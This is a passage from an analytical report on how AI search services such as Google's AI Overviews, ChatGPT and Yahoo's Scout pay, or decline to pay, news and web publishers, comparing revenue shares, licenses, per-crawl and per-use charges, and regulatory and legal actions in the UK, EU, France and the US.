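OpenAI has many users, and its ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August 2026 and $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday. If OpenAI shared that revenue under Perplexity's 25% cap, publishers would get at most $250 million a year at the August rate and $750 million at the later one. The actual payments would be lower because some ads appear beside replies that use no web pages, but they could still be several times the estimated $50 million a year that News Corp gets from its OpenAI license.

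Sharing advertising revenue would be expensive for a company that is still losing money. Perplexity took a much smaller risk because it promised publishers a percentage before it had any ads, and then sold hardly any. ProRata has a stronger reason to pay publishers because it needs their sites to reach readers. So far the offers have come from companies with little advertising revenue to share, though three companies are too few to establish a rule.

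OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed its position since June, although its advertising has continued to grow. It has signed deals with the ad technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Digiday reports that OpenAI's new Business Hub shows publishers how visible they are in ChatGPT and how many clicks they get, though OpenAI had to revise the hub's terms after concerns that they could restrict businesses' legal claims. To work out what a revenue share would be worth, publishers would also need to know how much ads earn beside the answers they appear in.

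## What Google pays for content in AI answers

In October 2024, Google began rolling out ads in AI Overviews to US users of its mobile app. In a demonstration for reporters, a search for how to get a grass stain out of jeans produced AI-written instructions, followed by ads for Tide and OxiClean. A Google spokesperson said the company would not share ad revenue with publishers cited in the overviews (Heinzl, 2024, *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results*).

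Google doesn't appear to have changed that position. It now pays about 100 websites for contributing to AI answers, but hasn't said that these payments are linked to ads. It also pays European news publishers for showing previews of their articles. In France, it calculates those fees from the ad revenue of its results pages, so they are the closest thing to a revenue share that Google pays for search results.

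### How the AI contribution pilot works

The new scheme first appeared publicly in April 2026, when Google's help pages mentioned an "AI contribution pilot". Search Engine Roundtable guessed, in *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026), that it was a report showing site owners how AI answers cite their pages. In June, a Google vice president mentioned a pilot for websites whose content makes AI answers fresher and more factual through grounding (Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*). Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported the details in September in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*.

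Google approaches the publishers it wants. They accept the terms in Search Console, the free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in Google's search results, and can leave at any time. A new panel shows them how much they have earned each month. The amount they receive may differ from the amount shown because of tax deductions or local payment thresholds.

Pages can earn money from Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot app. A page earns money only if it contributes "significantly" while Google's model is generating the answer, according to the Google help document quoted in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026). Google may also use pages after that to confirm facts or add links, but it doesn't pay for those uses.

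Suppose the model bases a tent recommendation on two reviews. Google's software then finds a third review that agrees and links to it below the answer. The first two could earn money, but the third would not, even if it is the only one the reader sees.

In the *MegaMem* experiment, a change in how the system added sources after writing its answers doubled the number of documents it listed without improving the answers. Such a change would not affect anyone's payment under Google's rule, which is an advantage over paying for citations.

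However, Google hasn't said what counts as significant. If it required a page to supply a fifth of an answer, eight pages that each supplied an eighth would all earn nothing. It also hasn't said how it treats two pages with the same information. If it measures what the answer would lose without each page, as the leave-one-out method does, neither would qualify.

### What participants have earned

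The Information published the first figures on September 29, 2026, for only a few of the roughly 100 participants. The last column converts these figures into visits, using the earlier estimate of 2.1 cents per visit to a news site.

| Participant | Reported earnings | Visits that would earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| One early participant | over $1 million a year | over 48 million a year |
| One that joined a few months earlier | $50,000 to $60,000 so far | 2.4 to 2.9 million |
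| Several small sites | under $1,000 over several months | under 48,000 |

For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, applied this figure to the whole pilot, but it describes only the bottom of the range. The Information reported that the early participant's $1 million from Google was a more substantial part of that publisher's revenue. Rijo points out that for $1 million to be 0.1% of a publisher's ad revenue, the publisher would need $1 billion in ad revenue.

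For the sites it does describe, the payment is tiny compared with what they have probably lost. Suppose a site earns $300,000 a year from ads, half of it from visitors who come through Google Search. If AI Overviews have cut those visits by a sixth, the site earns $150,000 from them instead of $180,000, a loss of $30,000. A payment of 0.1% of its ad revenue is $300, or 1% of that loss.

Sites about niche subjects with loyal readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Perhaps few other pages have the same information, so the model depends more on theirs. Or people may just ask Google a lot of questions about anime and games.

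The reported payments are weak evidence of what Google would pay a large newspaper. Several larger publishers have turned down the pilot, hoping for a better offer. Davies and Guaglione found that the pilot appealed more to small and midsize publishers, and that many of the publishers Google approached were not in the news business.

Some participants hope to learn what content Google values for its AI answers so that they can produce more of it, but they can't learn much from one monthly figure. If a gaming site publishes 100 articles in a month and its earnings rise by $200, the increase could come from one new guide, a hundred small contributions or an old article that became useful. An executive at one participating publisher told The Information that Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses publishers' content and decides what that content is worth.

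### How the pilot differs from AdSense

| | AdSense for content | AI contribution pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 68% on average for ads bought through Google Ads | none published |
| What earns money | a view of an ad on the publisher's page | a contribution that Google judges significant |
| Reporting | earnings, ad views and page views | monthly earnings |
| Link to advertising income | payment is a share of what the ad earns | none stated |

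Some pilot participants told The Information that they had no idea how Google calculated their payments, which changed from month to month without explanation. Unlike AdSense publishers, participants can't check whether their earnings fell because they had fewer ad views or because they earned less from each one.

Since June 2026, Search Console has shown site owners how often their pages appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). A site that earned $500 in a month with 200,000 of these impressions could calculate that it earned $2.50 per thousand. But the impressions can include links that Google added after writing the answer, which earn nothing, and the $500 can include money from the Gemini app, which these reports don't cover. This rate could therefore change even if Google paid the same amount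 for each contribution.

Because payments in the pilot aren't linked to advertising, a site about the Ottoman Empire could earn money even from answers that carry no ads. But the published rules don't require Google to pay participants more if its ad revenue from AI answers doubles.

Even if all 100 participants earned $1 million a year, Google would pay only $100 million, or about 0.4% of the roughly $27 billion a year that searches with AI Overviews bring in by the lower of the earlier estimates. Several participants earn far less than $1 million.

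Unlike a site that drops AdSense, a site that leaves the pilot has no ad space to sell elsewhere. Google can presumably keep using the site's pages for free unless the owner also opts out of AI features through a separate control.

Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione call the pilot a legal fig leaf. Google says it is an early test of how best to reward high-quality content, on top of the traffic it already sends. Both could be right, since a small pilot is a sensible way to test an attribution method and also lets Google tell regulators that it pays for content.

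### Extended News Previews

Google's payments to European news publishers are much broader. Under Article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, online platforms need a news publisher's permission to show more than links and very short extracts of its articles. Google licenses longer extracts and small images for its search results through a standard agreement called Extended News Previews (ENP). By June 2026, it was paying more than 5,500 European publications under this agreement, according to Erickson.

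Google's *The Extended News Previews Program* describes the fee as a fixed annual amount, paid in equal monthly installments. Publishers can usually end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and those that never sign can still appear in search results. Nothing on the help page suggests the fee depends on advertising.

In France, however, it does. The French competition authority investigated how Google arrived at its offers and published the method in Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03* (2024), with the percentages blacked out. For Google Search, it worked like this:

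1. Google took a sample of 1% of its search traffic in France and picked out the results pages that showed previews of press articles.
2. It divided the ad revenue of each page equally among the unpaid results on it. If a page earned €1 and had ten unpaid results, each result was worth 10 cents. If three of the ten were press articles with previews, Google counted 30 cents.
3. It estimated the total for all eligible publishers in France and applied a confidential percentage.
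4. It added smaller amounts for Google News, for Discover and for indirect benefits.
5. It divided the result among publishers according to how many visits each got from search engines, with a bonus for general news.

If the percentage in the third step were 10%, a figure made up for this example, the three articles would add 3 cents to the publishers' money. Google has said only that the real rate is within the range paid for other rights of this kind.

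The fee is therefore fixed during the year, but ad revenue determines its size. Some of the French contracts also required Google to recalculate the Search part of the fee every January from the previous year's ad revenue. If the revenue attributed to press articles rose by 10% and the publisher's share of the total stayed the same, the Search part would also rise by 10%.

Google's payments to press publishers under French law are the nearest precedent for sharing ad revenue from AI answers. Google has divided the ad revenue from a results page among websites that didn't sell the ads, and paid some of them a percentage, because French law bases the payment on the platform's direct and indirect revenues from using press articles. The law covers only the press, so a recipe blog that appears beside a newspaper in the results gets nothing. Google may use a different method in other European countries.

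### What the French authority objected to

The Autorité fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking its commitments about these negotiations. Publishers couldn't reproduce Google's offers from the information it gave them. One publisher received the explanation of the method more than four months after signing the contract.

Google's method also ignored differences between publishers. Visits from search engines are a poor measure of how much Google uses a site's articles, because some publishers may get many more clicks per appearance than others. Google also paid nothing to publications whose fee was under €100, which suggests that the formula produced very small amounts for some sites, as in the AI pilot.

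An equal split among results also ignores their position. The first result attracts 20 to 30% of clicks, and the second and third attract 5 to 10% each. Google replied that accounting for position would greatly reduce the amount for publishers, because press articles often appear near the bottom of the page. The Autorité accepted the equal split because it was more favorable to all publishers.

The largest disagreement was over indirect revenue. Someone may come to Google for the news and later search for a hotel, a search that earns Google much more. Google based its payment for all such benefits on an amount equal to less than 1% of its French search advertising revenue. The Autorité considered this far too low, partly because sessions that included Google News or Discover earned Google over 50% more on average than other sessions. But people who read the news on Google may use it more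 anyway, so the difference doesn't show that the news caused the extra revenue.

Google did not contest the findings and promised to drop the €100 minimum, use its own count of how often each publisher's articles appeared, and set the amount for indirect revenue at least as high as the amount for direct Search revenue. That last change could roughly double the part of the fee that comes from Search.

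French publishers now also get much better information than participants in the AI pilot. Under the version of Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1* (2026) that took effect on March 31, Google must tell each publisher it negotiates with how much Search ad revenue is associated with that publisher's articles each month. It must also report the ad revenue from up to six further searches in the same visit. If Google attributes €200,000 of Search revenue to a newspaper and offers the newspaper €10,000, the newspaper can calculate that the offer is 5% of that revenue.

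### How much ad revenue comes from news

Google says news earns it very little. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company removed European news from its services. Users used Google less for news but kept using it for searches that were more commercial. The change in ad revenue was too small to distinguish from zero.

The French method counts the ad revenue on pages where news appears, including revenue Google would have earned without the news, while this experiment measures only the revenue Google loses when news is removed. The experiment is a leave-one-out test of the entire European press, and publishers would be owed almost nothing if payments were based on it.

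The same disagreement would arise over AI answers if Google offered to share only the extra ad revenue that overviews bring in, which may be close to zero. French law avoids this problem because it refers to revenue from using the articles and does not require proof that Google would have earned less without them.

This kind of experiment also can't show what would happen if Google lost the news permanently and a competitor kept it. Some people might then switch to the competitor for all their searches, including those advertisers pay most to appear beside.

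### Applying the French method to AI answers

ENP payments already cover articles that Google shows in its AI search features, according to Erickson. French publishers complain that Google introduced these features without first asking them or paying them separately (PPC Land, *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic*). Both accounts can be true if the existing fee covers the additional use. In its 2024 decision, the Autorité left open whether the press publishers' right applies to AI services.

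Google hasn't explained how it counts an AI Overview when it divides a page's ad revenue, and the choice could greatly affect how much publishers receive. Suppose a page earns €1 and has ten ordinary results below an overview that links to five articles. If the overview counts as one result, it gets one eleventh of the revenue, and each linked article gets 1.8 cents. If each linked article counts as a separate result, there are fifteen results and each gets 6.7 cents. Google would then apply its confidential percentage to either amount.

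That percentage would have to be quite high to make up for lost visits. It would have to be 36%, the break-even share calculated earlier for news sites, if press sites' share of the lost income matched their share of the results.

### The News AI pilot and later changes

Google's third scheme, the News AI pilot, is a set of commercial partnerships with news publishers, initially including The Guardian, Der Spiegel, El País and The Washington Post. According to Press Gazette, Google pays them for "extended display rights" and for delivering content through channels such as APIs, which let its software fetch articles directly. One of the first tests put AI-written summaries of articles on the publishers' own pages in Google News. PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns* notes that Google has not disclosed how much it pays.

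The program grew from more than 200 publications in June 2026 to 400 by October 15, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026). Google pays publishers for delivering content and letting it use that content to develop AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). There is no sign that the payments depend on how often an article contributes to an AI answer or on the ads beside the answer.

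Google doesn't seem to have announced any major change to these schemes since mid-October. It hasn't published a formula for the AI contribution pilot, opened the pilot to every website or offered publishers a percentage of the ad revenue from AI answers.

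## Payments that do not depend on advertising

A publisher offered a percentage of ad revenue can compare it with other kinds of payment. According to Rijo, Prebid's guide to AI payments describes contracts negotiated directly with an AI company, charges for each page a crawler fetches, and charges for each use of a page. A fourth option, a collective license that thousands of publishers sell together, was first bought in November 2026.

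### Direct licenses

In a direct deal, the AI company pays the publisher under a contract and no intermediary takes a cut. At the top of the range, OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp about $50 million a year.

If OpenAI's $50 million annual fee to News Corp is fixed, it doesn't depend on ChatGPT's ad sales or on how often ChatGPT uses News Corp's articles. OpenAI would pay $50 per use at a million uses a year, 5 cents at a billion, and a tenth of a cent at 50 billion. If the fee also covers other things, such as training, the price per use in an answer is lower than these figures.

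Few publishers can get such a contract. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) quotes John Boyden of the licensing group RSL, who says compensation is "effectively zero" for the vast majority. An AI company has little reason to negotiate with a recipe blog when the legal fees would exceed the price of a license. Even large publishers may now be too late. One publishing executive told Pachal that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Pachal also reports that a consultant who tracks AI in newsrooms considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed.

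### Charges for each page crawled

Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of more than a fifth of the web, launched Pay Per Crawl in 2025. According to Cloudflare, a crawler that requests a page either signals that it will pay or receives the response "402 Payment Required" with a price. Cloudflare bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share and passes the rest to the publisher. Publishers can charge as little as $0.001 per page, which brings in $1,000 per million fetches before Cloudflare takes its share.

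Amazon's cloud business similarly lets sites charge crawlers per request, with payment in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. Amazon supplies the payment system, and the company running the crawler pays the charge. No public figures seem to exist for what sites have earned this way, or for any usage-based payments Amazon makes for its own AI products. Amazon does pay the New York Times roughly $20 million a year, but under a direct license.

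The weakness of these charges is that an AI company can fetch a page once, keep a copy and use it in any number of answers. The IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, says that crawlers do come back. But AdExchanger's *Behind the IAB Tech Lab’s new initiative to deal with AI scraping* points out that a few extra fetches do not make up for the payment per visit that publishers are used to.

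Conroy writes for Cloudflare in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to refetching pages that haven't changed. Cloudflare is testing signals that would let crawlers skip those pages. This would reduce publishers' server costs but also remove fetches they could have charged for.

Publishers also face competition from brokers that crawl the web and resell it. Exa charges AI developers $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, exactly Cloudflare's minimum price. If a broker has the gardening site's article on tomato blight, an AI company can buy it from the broker for a tenth of a cent, and the gardening site may get nothing. A publisher therefore has to block brokers before it can charge anyone else. People Inc. sees tens of thousands of different bots a day and blocks all but 38, according to Pachal.

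### Charges for each use

In July 2026, Cloudflare began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. One of its first partners, Ceramic.ai, sells web search to AI developers and pays participating publishers when their pages appear in its results. Those publishers can also see which queries led to their pages and how high the pages ranked. Another of the first partners, You.com, lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them.

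Cloudflare hasn't announced what Ceramic pays, but Ceramic's prices suggest a limit. Ceramic charges developers 25 cents per 1,000 queries. If each query returned ten pages and Ceramic gave publishers all the revenue, a page would earn 2.5 cents per thousand appearances. The same page would earn $1 per thousand fetches at Cloudflare's minimum price. To pay publishers more than 2.5 cents, Ceramic would have to raise its prices or lose money.

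The IAB Tech Lab has proposed another version, in which the AI company sends the user's question to the publisher and gets relevant content back. An agreed rate or bidding would set the price, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab launches content monetization protocols for AI working group*.

Microsoft runs the Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set the license terms and receive reports on how AI products use their work. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* promises access for publishers of all sizes, though the company designed the marketplace with large ones such as the Associated Press. The first buyer was Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

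Microsoft doesn't appear to have disclosed any payments. People Inc. reported 24% growth in licensing revenue around the time it joined, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, but Apple News accounted for part of that growth, and the work with Microsoft had barely begun.

A marketplace saves a small site from negotiating with every AI company. But the marketplace usually handles pricing and billing, and publishers have no direct relationship with the AI products that use their work, according to Prebid's *What this task force is trying to solve*. Prebid proposes software called PARSE that would ask several marketplaces at once for content and prices. This should bring in more buyers, but it could also help them find the cheapest of several similar articles, such as tent reviews. Prebid expects publishers to benefit only indirectly.

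Prebid's second proposal, RAMP, would pay publishers for every retrieval and keep cryptographic records of each transaction. Two publishers are adopting it, but TollBit, a marketplace with more than 7,000 sites, won't until others do.

### The Internet Licensing Collective

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit, licenses the work of more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners as a package. It grew out of the RSL Collective and launched in November 2026 with Yahoo's answer engine, Scout, as its first commercial customer, according to Schwartz's *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (2026).

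In April, Boyden said that publishers could join for free, leave after a month and still sell their own licenses. The collective keeps part of the licensing money to cover its costs, as the American music rights organization ASCAP does.

Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to everything in the collective. The amount is secret, but Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that it depends on what ILC co-founder Doug Leeds calls "demand-side revenue". This presumably means what Scout earns from its users and advertisers. Leeds also said the percentage charged rises with revenue, so that new companies can afford to start. If the rate were 5% on revenue of $10 million and 10% on revenue of $100 million, the fee would rise from $500,000 to $10 million.

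The ILC's fee therefore depends partly on advertising. If Scout earns most of its money from ads, publishers get a share of ad revenue through a common pool. But because the pool covers all of Scout's answers, a newspaper can be paid when its political reporting informs an answer that carries no ads.

The collective divides the fee according to how AI products use each publisher's content and whether they credit the publisher. For example, a publisher might earn less for an article used to check a fact than the Associated Press would for detailed election results displayed with credit (quoted in Deck, 2026, excerpting Guaglione).

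Suppose a fact check counts as one point and a credited display as three. If $1,000 is divided among 200 checks and 100 displays, they total 500 points, so each check earns $2 and each display $6. Google's pilot would not pay for a check made after its model has written the answer.

If Scout used twice as many articles and its revenue stayed the same, each use would earn half as much. The RSL Collective had described royalties for every AI output, which would let payments grow with use. One advantage of the blanket fee over such royalties is that Yahoo saves nothing by using fewer sources or leaving out a credit, because its fee stays the same.

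Yahoo's decision to sign is weak evidence that a company with no publishing business would do the same, because Boyden had already named Yahoo among the publishers that RSL represented.

The total may also be small for now. If Scout earned $20 million a year and paid 10%, 3,000 members would receive an average of $667 each before the collective's costs. The consultancy Mather Economics has estimated that collective licensing could give publishers 15 to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That estimate is based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and a model of how AI improves with more training data, so we can't infer much from it about what Scout's answers are worth.

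### Terms compared with an advertising split

| | Who loses if ads sell badly | Small sites | How a publisher can check payments | Does payment rise with use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct license | AI company, until the contract ends | Rarely included | Against the contract | Not with a fixed fee |
| Charge per crawl | AI company | Can join, if crawlers will pay | Against its own server logs | Only with new fetches |
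| Charge per use | AI company | Can join | From the buyer's or marketplace's reports | Yes |
| ILC license | Both, if the buyer relies on ads | Can join free | Shared rules, but usage data from the buyer | Total rises with revenue |
| Advertising split | Both | Possible on standard terms | From the platform's ad and source records | Only if answers carry ads |

Fixed prices protect publishers from weak ad sales only for a while. If an AI company earns $2.60 in advertising from 1,000 answers and pays $4 for the pages used to write them, it loses $1.40 before computing costs. It can cut the loss by using fewer paid pages or by letting the model answer from its training. An advertising split always leaves the company some of the ad money, so the company has less reason to avoid publishers' work.

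Small sites can join most of these schemes, but may earn very little from them. At a tenth of a cent per use, a gardening site that contributes to 5,000 answers a month would earn $5. It would earn the same amount from about 240 visits, at the earlier estimate of 2.1 cents a visit.

A charge per crawl is the easiest for publishers to check, because each payment matches a request in their own logs. A charge per use rewards a publisher's contribution better, but the use happens on the buyer's computers, so publishers depend on the buyer's records, much as they would with an advertising split.

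### Dollars per 1,000 answers

No large platform has published what it pays for each use of a page. Cloudflare's $0.001 can serve as an example if an AI company pays it every time a page contributes to an answer, instead of once per fetch:

payment per 1,000 answers = 1,000 × pages used per answer × price per use

With four pages per answer, publishers get $4. The table uses the earlier revenue estimates to compare this with the half of advertising revenue that ProRata promises.

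| Per 1,000 answers | Ad revenue | Half of ad revenue | Four pages at $0.001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, trending queries | $0.93 | $0.47 | $4.00 |
| ChatGPT, ads on 13% of answers | $2.60 | $1.30 | $4.00 |
| ChatGPT, ads on 26% of answers | $5.20 | $2.60 | $4.00 |
| AI Overviews, all ads on the page | $14.40 | $7.20 | $4.00 |
| ChatGPT, Emarketer forecast for 2030 | $41.00 | $20.50 | $4.00 |

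The advertising split pays publishers more than the price per use once 1,000 answers bring in over $8 in advertising revenue. If each answer used eight pages, the threshold would be $16. On these estimates, ChatGPT's sources would earn more from the price per use today, but more from the split in 2030 if the price stayed the same.

The two methods also pay different publishers. In the earlier example of a thousand tent answers and a thousand election answers, the total payments are nearly equal, but sharing half of the ad revenue gives the tent sites $7.50 and the newspapers nothing, while a price per use gives each group $4.

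A news site lost $5.25 per 1,000 answers from AI Overviews. If each answer uses four pages, a price of about 0.13 cents per use would replace that loss, which is only a third more than Cloudflare's minimum price.

If the AI company instead pays the same $0.001 for each fetch, publishers' income depends almost entirely on how long the company keeps its copies. If one copy of each page serves 1,000 answers, the four pages bring publishers less than half a cent per 1,000 answers. If the company fetches every page again for each answer and, like ChatGPT in the research Pachal cites, uses only 15% of what it retrieves, it has to fetch about 27 pages to use four. Publishers would then get about $27 per 1,000 answers, though a company facing that bill would presumably start keeping copies.

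A contract could also guarantee publishers $0.001 per use or half of the ad revenue, whichever is higher. Publishers would get $4 per 1,000 ChatGPT answers now and $20.50 in 2030 if the forecast is right. The AI company would bear the losses while ads sell badly and share the gains later, so it would probably want a lower percentage in return.

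## Whether publishers can make a platform share

Google has little reason to offer publishers better terms while it can use their pages for free. A publisher can drop AdSense and stay in Google's search results, but until June 2026 it had no comparable way to opt out of AI Overviews.

### Why refusing was costly

Because Google uses one crawler for both search and AI Overviews, a publisher that blocked it lost its search visitors too. The publisher could instead add a nosnippet tag to each article, which tells Google not to show its text. In 2019, a Google executive warned that results reduced to a title, address and thumbnail would get 45% fewer clicks, according to Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*. AI Overviews seem to have cut clicks from Google by about a sixth across all searches, so the tag could have reduced a publisher's clicks more than the overviews did.

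Google also offered a control called Google-Extended, which keeps a site out of Gemini model training and out of answers in the Gemini app. It did not keep a site out of AI Overviews.

### The UK order and Google's new control

On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features without losing their place in ordinary results. The CMA had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the regulator impose rules on the company without first showing that it broke the law.

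The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so a recipe blog has the same rights as a newspaper. Google may not rank a site lower for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click their content in AI answers.

Google announced its own control the same day, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A switch in Search Console removes a whole site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, so the site gets no visits from these features. Google may still use the site's pages to help its systems understand the language of searches and web pages, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*.

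| What a site can do | Does it keep pages out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Block Google's search crawler | Yes | Loses its search visitors |
| Add nosnippet to its articles | Yes | 45% fewer clicks, by Google's 2019 estimate |
| Use Google-Extended | No | None |
| Use the new Search Console control | Yes | None, according to Google |

Google first tested the switch with some UK site owners. In September, it planned to offer the switch worldwide but had not yet done so, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The main parts of the UK order took effect on December 3, the date PPC Land (2026) had reported in advance. From March 3, 2027, Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages, so a newspaper could leave its recipes in AI answers and take its investigations out. The order covers only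 answers shown to people in the UK and expires in October 2030.

The order gives publishers less than they asked for. They wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which would have let them bargain over each, but the CMA thought extra controls could make the choice too complicated. Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned from a page, and it can still use copies of the page in open-source datasets. Several publishers also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA rejected this as more expensive than better controls. Publishers therefore have to trust Google to respect their choice after it has collected their pages, and the CMA checks whether it does.

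### What one site's exit changes

Opting out keeps a site's content out of the AI answer, but the answer usually stays on the results page and still takes clicks from publishers. Agarwal and Sen make this point about the CMA's approach. In their experiment, links inside AI Overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

If that 8% applies to searches with an overview, 1,000 such searches bring about 30 visits through the overview's links, compared with the 250 visits that publishers lose. If five cited pages split those 30 visits equally, a site that opts out gives up six visits, worth about 13 cents. It gets almost none of the 250 back, because Google can write nearly the same overview from other pages.

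In the earlier tent example, reviews A and B both report that a tent stays dry. If only A's owner opts out, the answer still scores 10 out of 10, so Google has no reason to pay that owner to return. If both owners opt out, the score drops to 4. Together they can bargain over those six points, but each has an incentive to stay while the other leaves, because the one that stays gets the link and any payment.

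Publishers will find it harder to make a platform share when more of them carry the same information. In the experiment by Mobius and colleagues on news about Iran, an average of 22 publishers had carried each cited item, and all of them would have to leave before the fact disappeared from Google's answers. But about 27% of the items had only one publisher, and a site's threat to leave is much stronger when nobody else has its information.

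The CMA expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position. Some publishers told the regulator that they would feel unable to leave AI Overviews because the feature is so prominent, and asked it to speed up work on fair payment terms. The CMA replied that it would monitor whether publishers can obtain fair payment and bring forward further measures if needed. So far it has not required Google to pay or proposed a percentage.

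This may help explain why several large publishers have stayed out of Google's pilot in the hope of better terms. Waiting costs them little if the payments are small, though a better offer may never come. If a publisher had $100 million in annual advertising revenue and Google offered it 0.1% of that, refusing would mean giving up $100,000 a year. A one in ten chance of getting $1 million instead would be worth the same. A publisher that accepts a low price may also find it harder to argue later, to Google or to a regulator, that its work is worth more.

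### Competition cases in Europe

On December 9, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google breaks competition law by using publishers' content for AI without appropriate compensation or a workable way to refuse. The investigation could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. Publishers would not receive any of the fine.

In July 2026, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what would influence their decision. Reuters reports that their answers could determine the outcome of the case. If the Commission decides the opt-out is enough, the case could end without Google having to pay anyone. The calculation above suggests why many publishers would not consider the opt-out enough.

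The latest step seems to be a complaint that five French publishing organizations announced on October 29. The organizations, which represent publishers including magazines, trade publications and independent news sites, say they are submitting evidence gathered since AI Overviews launched in France on July 22. They haven't published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision.

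In a separate complaint in August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). This may be the most promising route to a revenue share, because French law already bases Google's payments to the press on the revenue it earns from using their articles.

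### Lawsuits in the United States

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg each sued Google in 2025. They argued that Google used its dominance in search to make publishers either supply content for AI answers without payment or risk becoming less visible in search.

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on September 30, 2026. Penske had claimed that Google broke a long-standing exchange of content for traffic. Mehta ruled that publishers had only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement", according to *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026).

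Mehta had already dismissed a similar case in March. The publisher in that case accused Google of illegal tying, which normally means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. Mehta found that Google Search and AI Overviews were not separate products, Press Gazette reported. He also pointed out that publishers were supplying content to Google, not being made to buy a second product from it.

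These rulings are a serious setback for publishers, particularly because Judge Mehta ruled against Google in 2024 in a major case about its dominance in search. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Mehta wrote he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but that antitrust law could not replace legislation. Penske and Chegg can appeal, but there seem to be no reports that they have.

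The September ruling didn't decide whether AI Overviews violate copyright. A publisher that won on copyright could demand a license fee, but a court would not necessarily base the fee on advertising revenue. Agarwal and Sen suggest that their evidence of lost clicks could matter in a copyright case, since courts consider whether a new use replaces the original work.

### Google's case against compulsory payment

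Google says it will pay for access to content it can't otherwise get, such as archives and specialized databases, but not for training on public web pages. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that a June 2026 Google policy paper called deals for non-public content the most likely to last. The policy paper also mentions the pilot that pays websites for contributing to AI answers, so Google hasn't entirely ruled out paying for public pages.

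Before the UK order, Google policy executive Roxanne Carter also told UK lawmakers that an AI answer might call for payment if it names or links to a source, but not if it does neither. An unnamed publishing executive quoted by Digiday objects that leaving out the credit doesn't reduce what Google gained from the work. A payment rule based on this distinction would also give Google a reason to name fewer sources.

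Another argument is that Google already gives publishers valuable links. It has added more links inside answers and now labels sites that users prefer or subscribe to. People are twice as likely to click a link with the preferred label, according to PPC Land. But people probably already like the sites they choose as preferred, so the label may not have caused all of the difference. Google hasn't shown that these changes make up for the clicks lost to overviews. They might have reduced the loss since Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which ended in February 2026, before Google introduced most of them.

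Google also told the CMA that publishers could free-ride if they had separate controls for training and for grounding outside search. To get traffic, they could let Google use their pages in answers while withholding them from the training that makes the answers possible. This is a reasonable concern about traffic-based deals, but Google also free-rides when it uses pages without paying toward the cost of writing them.

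When Canada was preparing a law on payments for news, Google objected to putting a price on links, which anyone on the web can normally create for free. This objection is strong against a fee for each link, because Google could avoid the fee by linking to fewer sites. It is weaker against a percentage of the ad revenue from AI answers, because Google would be paying for the use of the text and would owe the same total however many links an answer had.

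### What news payment laws have achieved

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let the government designate platforms, which then had to negotiate with news publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week that February, until the government agreed to amend the law. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine but signed deals with publishers instead.

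The government never designated either company. The threat of designation alone led to payments of about US$140 million a year, according to the MediaPost estimate mentioned earlier. But the threat became less effective over time, and in March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals.

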